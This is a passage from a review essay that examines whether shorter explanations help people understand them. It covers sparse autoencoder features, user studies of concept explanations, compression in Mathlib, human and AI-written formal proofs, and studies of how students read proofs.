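This result is appealing, but the researchers themselves judged which features were interpretable. They described a random sample of features from each SAE, ranging from common to rare, and report no ratings or tests with other people. Their judgement also depends on what the features are for. Strokes are better building blocks, but a person who wants to know what an image shows may find "looks like this 7" easier to understand than a list of strokes. The researchers suggest that description length could make evaluating SAEs less subjective and less expensive, but it can't replace such an evaluation without a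 test of whether it predicts what people understand.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used description length to argue for features made of several directions, called blocks. Blocks described the activations of a large vision model in fewer bits than SAEs did, and the concepts they recovered typically had two to four dimensions. In a picture of a rabbit, for example, a single block covers the face, and different positions within it correspond to the nose and the eyes. A reader then has fewer concepts to learn, but has to understand what different positions within each one mean instead of learning a single label.

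### From bits to readers

Two later theoretical papers co-written by Ayonrinde deal more directly with what makes an explanation good. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) divides simplicity into three measures that may rank explanations differently: parsimony, the number of entities an explanation proposes; conciseness, the number of bits it takes given some background theory; and Kolmogorov complexity. In the GPT-2 example, the preferred explanation depends on what is counted. Counting active features favours the dictionary with one entry per text, counting dictionary items favours raw activity (768 against 25,000), and counting bits favours the SAE.

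Making conciseness depend on background theory is a useful step, because an explanation can then be short for an expert and long for a beginner. But the framework ranks explanations by what its authors call explanatory virtues, which they define as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Being easy to use is not a virtue in this sense unless it also indicates truth. They take the connection to readers largely from earlier philosophical work, remarking that "compression and comprehension are closely linked". One of their virtues is close to MDL in another form. They call an explanation E hard to vary if no small change to it increases

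log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k is a measure of complexity. With the signs reversed, these are the two terms that MDL adds up. So an explanation that is hard to vary is one that no small edit can make shorter overall.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, define the length of an explanation in a human-comprehensible language, which is the length that the claim about understanding needs. They recognise that this length depends on the reader's goals, prior knowledge and ability to compute. Measuring it directly would require people, so they replace it with an upper bound that has two parts:

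length of the explanation ≤ representation complexity + interpretation complexity.

Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the network's parts and how they connect, which a computer can calculate. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to concepts a person has. Researchers can restructure a network into simpler parts without changing what it computes, which reduces representation complexity but may increase interpretation complexity. Gauderis and colleagues warn that "a concise description is not necessarily easy for a human to interpret." If the restructuring saves 100 bits of representation complexity but adds 150 bits of interpretation complexity, the bound gets worse by 50 bits.

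One proof shows that shortening a representation makes it no harder to interpret if the code gives shorter codewords to whatever people find easier to interpret. The proof is correct, but it assumes this link between codeword length and ease of interpretation, which experiments would have to establish by finding out what people find easy. Even then, the guarantee applies only to an upper bound on the explanation's length. The bound can fall from 1,000 bits to 800 while the explanation itself grows from 500 to 600.

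Gauderis and colleagues suggest that short codes and human concepts may agree because the regularities a network uses to solve a task are often ones that people use to understand it. They call a version of this idea the weak principle of explanatory optimism and present it as a conjecture. They also note that standard measures of complexity are poor models of people because they assume unlimited computing capacity. For example, the recursive definition of an even number is short but slow to apply.

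### How many concepts can people use?

The most relevant experiment with people predates this work and did not use SAEs. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied explanations of a network that classifies photographs of scenes. Each explanation adds up scores for the concepts present in an image. One explanation of "bedroom" uses 37 concepts and begins with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky.

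Researchers recruited 125 people online and assigned them to explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or to ten example images for each class. As people with concept explanations ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, a computer calculated the scores for four possible classes. The researchers then checked whether the class with the highest score matched the network's output. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

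| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Accuracy was highest with eight concepts, but only by about one percentage point, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 22 to 27 points. The study gives no real evidence that shorter explanations improved prediction, though with groups of this size it could have missed a moderate effect. Recognition did get worse with more concepts. People spent about 2.2 seconds on each concept when there were eight and 1.4 seconds when there were 32, so they may have looked less carefully.

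This is close to a fair test of length. The researchers used the same images for every group and chose only images for which the explanation, given the correct concepts, matched the network's output, so the explanations were equally faithful on those images. But the computer did the arithmetic, which removed most of the work of applying an explanation. In the experiment with apartment prices, people had to apply the formula themselves, and their errors doubled when it had eight features instead of two. The two results are compatible if longer formulas are hard mainly because of the calculation.

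Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, partly because of people's stated preferences. After seeing how often explanations of each size matched the network, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. The researchers also found that many concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain, a difference that counting concepts doesn't measure. For example, all five concepts used to explain "bathroom", including "toilet" and "countertop", were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

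Other studies that vary length or sparsity mostly measure preference or trust, neither of which shows whether people could use the explanation. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), people compared explanations of how a computer had scheduled two meetings, and clearly preferred those that cited two people's preferences to those that cited three or four. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) studied image classifiers that first predict concepts and then use them to choose a class. They found that sparsity alone does not make such a model interpretable, because it can use very few concepts and still pick ones that are not in the image. Their combined measure of sparsity, correct concepts and accurate classification tracked people's trust more closely than any of the three alone.

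No study seems to have tested what people can do with the features of SAEs that differ in description length but have equal reconstruction error. The SAEs trained on handwritten digits would suit such a test because they already have equal error. Researchers could show people the active features for an image, but not the image, and ask which of several digits the features came from.

### Testing the labels

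Researchers have tested people's understanding of individual features more often. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a common test for vision networks. People see nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it very little, then pick the new image that activates it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) adapts this kind of test to text. Annotators read an explanation of an SAE feature and chose which of two similar passages activated it. They averaged 43.67 out of 50 with explanations from the best method, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

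That is a good score, and it measures comprehension rather than preference. But predicting when a feature is active is different from predicting what the model will do. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, illustrates this with a sentiment feature. The feature might predict a text's sentiment, allow researchers to change it, or be part of how the model determines it, and each of these claims needs a separate test.

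A label can also seem better than it is if people see only the inputs that activate a feature most strongly. Earlier human studies tested labels this way, according to Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. A neuron that responds strongly to dogs and weakly to many other animals could then pass as a "dog" neuron, because the test would leave out most of the inputs that the short label fails to explain. Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimate how well a label fits across all inputs, and they choose which inputs to show so that the ratings cost about a thirtieth as much as with random selection.

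A few studies ask people to predict a model's output. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people classified texts without help, then used concept-based explanations to predict the model's answers. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted an AI system's decisions in 20 trials with the help of explanations. The first study compared explanation methods and the second varied how correct the explanations were, so neither isolates the effect of length.

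Because such experiments are expensive, some researchers have also replaced the people with models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to predict the first one's outputs, with and without explanations, and uses the gain in accuracy to estimate how much the explanations would help people. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models as readers and tried extracting between 3 and 500 concepts from the model being explained. The best number was often very high, but the simulated readers saw only the most important concepts, so this doesn't show that they did better with longer explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as simulators can bypass the explanation, so a high score may show only that the simulator could guess the answer. Automated ratings of individual features have problems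 too. When Mencattini and colleagues checked several common measures of interpretability against their theory, none clearly passed, and an expensive one that relied on a language model did worse than much simpler ones.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey that defines an explanation's benefit as the gain in correct predictions, also proposes two measures that involve people. The first, debugging utility, is the increase in the share of errors that people can fix when they have the explanation. The second is agreement between people who interpret the same explanation, usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If two people agree on 80% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The survey cautions that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in the subject the model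 is used for, or the reverse.

As a human measure for SAEs, the survey recommends checking whether people and models describe a feature consistently. Consistency is easier to test than whether a description helps someone predict or repair the model, but it is weaker evidence of understanding. Two people can agree that a feature means "formal language" without either being able to predict what the model will do when the feature is active.

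## Definitions and proofs: compression in mathematics

Mathematical names have exact definitions, whereas a label such as "formal language" describes a feature only loosely. A reader can therefore always replace a mathematical name with its definition and count how many symbols the name saves. The saving can be enormous when definitions build on one another.

In a language with no notation for powers, definitions can shorten a long product of x's: a is xx, b is aa, c is bb, and so on. Each definition takes three symbols, one for the new name and two for its parts. A product of 2ⁿ copies of x then needs n − 1 definitions and a last line of two symbols, or 3n − 1 symbols in all.

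| Copies of x | Symbols written out | Symbols with definitions | Names to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 11 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 29 | 9 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 59 | 19 |

One definition makes the text longer, but 19 nested definitions reduce a million symbols to 59. A reader who follows them also does only 20 multiplications instead of more than a million. But the reader has to learn 19 names, and learning names slowed people down in the experiments with rule sets.

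### The compression thesis

Formal mathematics contains everything that follows from a set of axioms, and most of it interests no one. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give a deliberately silly example. If you start with a few true statements, join every pair with "and", then do the same with the results, each step roughly squares the number of statements, so ten become 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. They describe the mathematics people do as a small ribbon within formal mathematics.

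*Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the mathematics humans discover and value is the part of formal mathematics that nested definitions, lemmas and theorems compress well. Other parts should resist compression. For example, complexity theorists believe that proving a typical unsatisfiable Boolean formula can never be true takes exponentially many steps, even with the help of definitions, because the proof has to check essentially every combination of values.

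The researchers compare two algebraic models, both monoids, which here means collections of strings that can be joined end to end. In the first model, the order of the symbols doesn't matter, so a string is just a count of each symbol. With a single symbol, the strings are the whole numbers, written as rows of ones. If 10, 100 and 1,000 also have names, every number up to 1,998 can be written with at most 27 symbols (999 needs all 27: nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones). Adding a name for 10,000 extends the range to 19,998, with at most 36 symbols. Each further power of ten that gets a name multiplies the range by about ten and adds nine symbols to the maximum length.

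In the second model, order matters, and names help much less. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, strings of 100 letters in a two-letter alphabet. With 1,000 names added to the two letters, there are only about 1.02 × 10³⁰ strings of up to ten symbols, so some of the 100-letter strings need more than ten. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names of each length grows only polynomially, names can't guarantee shortening strings by more than a constant factor.

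A formal proof is a string in which order matters, so one might expect mathematics to resemble the second model. The researchers think that human mathematics behaves like the first, and they tested this on Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The version they used, from October 2025, has 463,719 definitions, lemmas, theorems and other elements. They measured three things for these elements:

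- Depth is the number of layers of names between the element and Lean's basic terms.
- Wrapped length is the number of tokens in the element as its author wrote it.
- Unwrapped length is the number of basic terms left after replacing every name with its definition, and every name in those definitions, all the way down.

The median wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens from the shallowest elements to those about 300 layers deep. Unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer. It also grows about 16-fold for every ten additional tokens of wrapped length, or about 0.4 bits per token. The longest element, from algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic terms. One seven-token abbreviation stands for 10⁴⁸ basic terms.

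Aksenov and colleagues conclude that these figures fit the first model and not the second. The squaring example casts some doubt on this, because its definitions nest just as well when the order of letters matters. The theorem about the second model covers every possible string, but mathematicians choose which strings to write and what to name. A computer could generate a worthless library in which every definition uses the previous one twice, and its unwrapped length would double with each layer too. The researchers had no formal mathematics from outside the ribbon to compare with Mathlib. They also leave open which names account for the compression, since they found little when they counted only definition-like elements as names. They propose using compression to measure how interesting a piece of mathematics is, but haven't yet compared this measure with mathematicians' judgements.

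Nobody can read 10¹⁰⁴ terms, so readers have to stop at the names. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine research mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* and found that some of the mathematicians' reading strategies did this. They sometimes relied on the authority of others who had read the proof, and sometimes read it in modules instead of line by line. An element 300 layers deep may be a few lines of text to a reader who already knows the names, but a beginner has to learn at least 300 things in sequence before reaching it.

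### Proofs by people and by machines

AI systems now write many formal proofs, so we can compare human proofs with others that are just as correct. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examines intermediate claims within a proof. For instance, to prove a ≤ c + 1 from a ≤ b and b ≤ c, an author may first prove a ≤ c. The author can always remove such a claim by copying its proof into each place that uses it. As with a named concept in a rule set, stating the claim shortens the whole proof only if the copies it avoids would take up more space than the claim adds.

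Intermediate claims, or lemmas, can make a proof much shorter. In 1984, the logician George Boolos gave an extreme example whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but would not fit in the physical universe without them. Lemmas shorten ordinary proofs far less.

Realized compression is the share of the available saving that an author obtains. Let S be the size of a proof with every intermediate claim removed, A its size with the author's useful claims put back, and G its size when a computer names every repeated part that is worth naming. The realized share for a collection of proofs is

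Σ log₂(S/A) / Σ log₂(S/G).

If S is 100 steps, A is 80 and G is 60, the author has obtained 0.32 of the available 0.74 bits, or 44%.

Aryal compiled 96 projects chosen at random from the 524 in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, along with three smaller AI-written collections. The human proofs came from Mathlib and two research efforts that were less polished than Mathlib. The table covers proofs of at least ten steps.

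| Collection | Proofs | Realized share | Realized share without automation | Proofs made longer by their claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 143,439 | 73% | 86% | 13% |
| Human research code | 3,195 | 61% | 82% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 25,927 | 31% | 55% | 40% |
| Sphere packing (Gauss) | 3,553 | 14% | 33% | 50% |
| Putnam competition (AxiomProver) | 353 | 30% | – | 67% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (Aristotle) | 29 | 33% | – | 55% |

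The fourth column leaves out proofs that call automated tactics, which are commands that make Lean generate part of a proof. These tactics often generate the same steps many times, and an author can't name anything inside their output. About 21% of OpenAI's proofs call them, compared with 4% of Mathlib's, which explains part of the gap. Proof length doesn't explain the gap, since among proofs of similar size, Mathlib realized more in every group from 30 steps up. The collections still overlap, and a randomly chosen OpenAI project has a higher realized share than a randomly chosen Mathlib project about 25% of the time, or 36% when proofs that call automated tactics are excluded.

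The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. On average, useful claims shorten Mathlib's proofs by about 2% out of a possible 2.7%, and OpenAI's by 2.4% out of a possible 7.7%. The measure also counts only exact repetition, so it excludes the savings from proving one general lemma and applying it to several different cases. When Aryal instead removed whole lemmas from each project, the median project grew to about 2.1 times its original size in Mathlib and 2.8 times in OpenAI's library, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

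Proofs in Mathlib use 74% of their intermediate claims only once. Stating such a claim separately always makes the proof slightly longer, because it doesn't replace any repeated steps, so these proofs aren't written simply to be as short as possible. The claim may still help a reader by marking a stage in the argument, as a heading does.

But these are sizes of proof terms, the detailed derivations that Lean builds from what the author typed, and people normally read the typed text. One Mathlib proof, about the determinant of a particular matrix, has 561,653 steps and could be cut to 21,052, but a tactic generated the repetition and few readers will ever look at it. The study didn't test whether people found the compressed proofs easier to follow.

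### Compressed because people wrote them

Human mathematics may be compressed because mathematicians can keep only a few lines in mind, so they have to split long arguments into lemmas and reuse them. Aksenov and colleagues similarly write that we have "limited storage for new concepts" and that compression suits our minds. On this reading, the steady 50 to 120 tokens per element reflects how much people are willing to write before they introduce another name. It doesn't follow that a 50-token definition is easier to understand than a 100-token one.

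Editing is another possible cause. Mathlib's reviewers shorten and rewrite proofs before accepting them, so some of its compression reflects the library's editorial standards. The human research code is evidence against editing being the whole explanation, because its realized share without automation is almost as high as Mathlib's, though this code comes from only 11 compiled projects. An AI system that can easily write thousands of steps also has less need to reuse anything, which would also produce the gap in the table. Researchers have to test readers to find out whether compression helps them as well as writers.

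### Students reading proofs

The most direct comparison of short and long proofs measured only readers' opinions. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, describes a study in which 16 students with some training in logic read four proofs of surprising conclusions from medical databases (for example, that amputating a finger counts as amputating the whole hand). Each student saw one proof as a long text, one as a short text, one as a long tree diagram and one as a short tree diagram. Students rated the short versions, which omitted or merged easy steps, as easier. They also ranked the short text well above the long one (median ranks of 2 and 3.5 out of 4).

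The researchers tested performance in two later experiments, but they compared trees with text and, in one case, interactive with static versions, rather than short proofs with long ones. In the first experiment, 173 people tended to rank trees above text but did no better with them. The average score was only 2.36 out of 12, so the test could easily have missed a difference. Alrabbaa and colleagues also point out that proofs can be too short. The shortest explanation of a conclusion just lists the premises it follows from, and a reader may accept every premise without seeing how they combine.

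In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) measured comprehension in 300 advanced mathematics students from leading American departments. Each student read a proof of one of two theorems. One theorem states that an equation has no solution other than zero, and the other states that there are infinitely many "triadic" primes, which leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Some students read an ordinary step-by-step proof, while others read a nested version that starts with a summary and fills in the details at later levels. For the theorem about primes, the nested version has more than twice as many words, partly because it explains how one might think of the key step.

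| Question | Theorem | Step-by-step | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a good summary | Equation | 63% | 76% |
| Recognise a good summary | Primes | 67% | 74% |
| Transfer the idea to another problem | Equation | 61% | 53% |
| Transfer the idea to another problem | Primes | 45% | 38% |
| Say how the proof uses a fact (two questions) | Equation | 85%, 85% | 88%, 80% |
| Say how the proof uses a fact | Primes | 54% | 40% |
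| Apply the idea to a diagram | Equation | 69% | 78% |
| Apply the proof to an example | Primes | 91% | 63% |

Only two differences were statistically reliable. The nested version helped students summarize the equation proof, and the step-by-step version helped them with the example about primes. So the longer text was better for one use and worse for another. Fuller and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step proof gave students a procedure they could follow with actual numbers, while the nested proof scattered that procedure across levels. In interviews, students complained that nested proofs jumped around and that they had to remember one part while looking for another. People reading rule sets with separate definitions may have had the same trouble.

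Even so, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the nested proof also changes the order and adds motivation. Other studies change the notation or give readers more help. In *Characterizing Reading Comprehension of Mathematical Texts*, Österholm gave 95 students an introduction to group theory, written either with symbols or entirely in ordinary language. Comprehension differed between the two versions, and Österholm concluded that students need more teaching in reading symbols. University students understood the symbolic version little better than school students did, although they had taken more mathematics. An earlier study by Watkins, which Österholm cites, found that symbols neither helped nor hindered students with little background and might help advanced ones.

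In the usability study in *Explorable Proofs* (2026), people wrote better descriptions of proofs after using interactive versions than after using a baseline. One of the theorems states that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. This is easy to see if we define m as n(n + 3). Then (n + 1)(n + 2) is m + 2, and the whole expression is m(m + 2) + 1, or (m + 1)². Defining m saves a few symbols, but it helps mainly because it shows which factors to multiply first. Naming a different part of the expression could save as many symbols without helping the reader see why the theorem is true.

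How much detail a proof needs also depends on the reader. In *Reflective Groupwork for Introductory Proof-Writing Courses* (2023), students compared proofs of one theorem and said what made one easier to understand. They mentioned a clear step-by-step progression nine times and having fewer cases twice. The paper notes that a proof with every step spelled out may suit learners but distract an experienced mathematician. Training can also help readers understand the same kind of text better. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis gave students a short booklet on explaining a proof's logical connections to themselves. In the first experiment, this raised their comprehension scores by almost one standard deviation.
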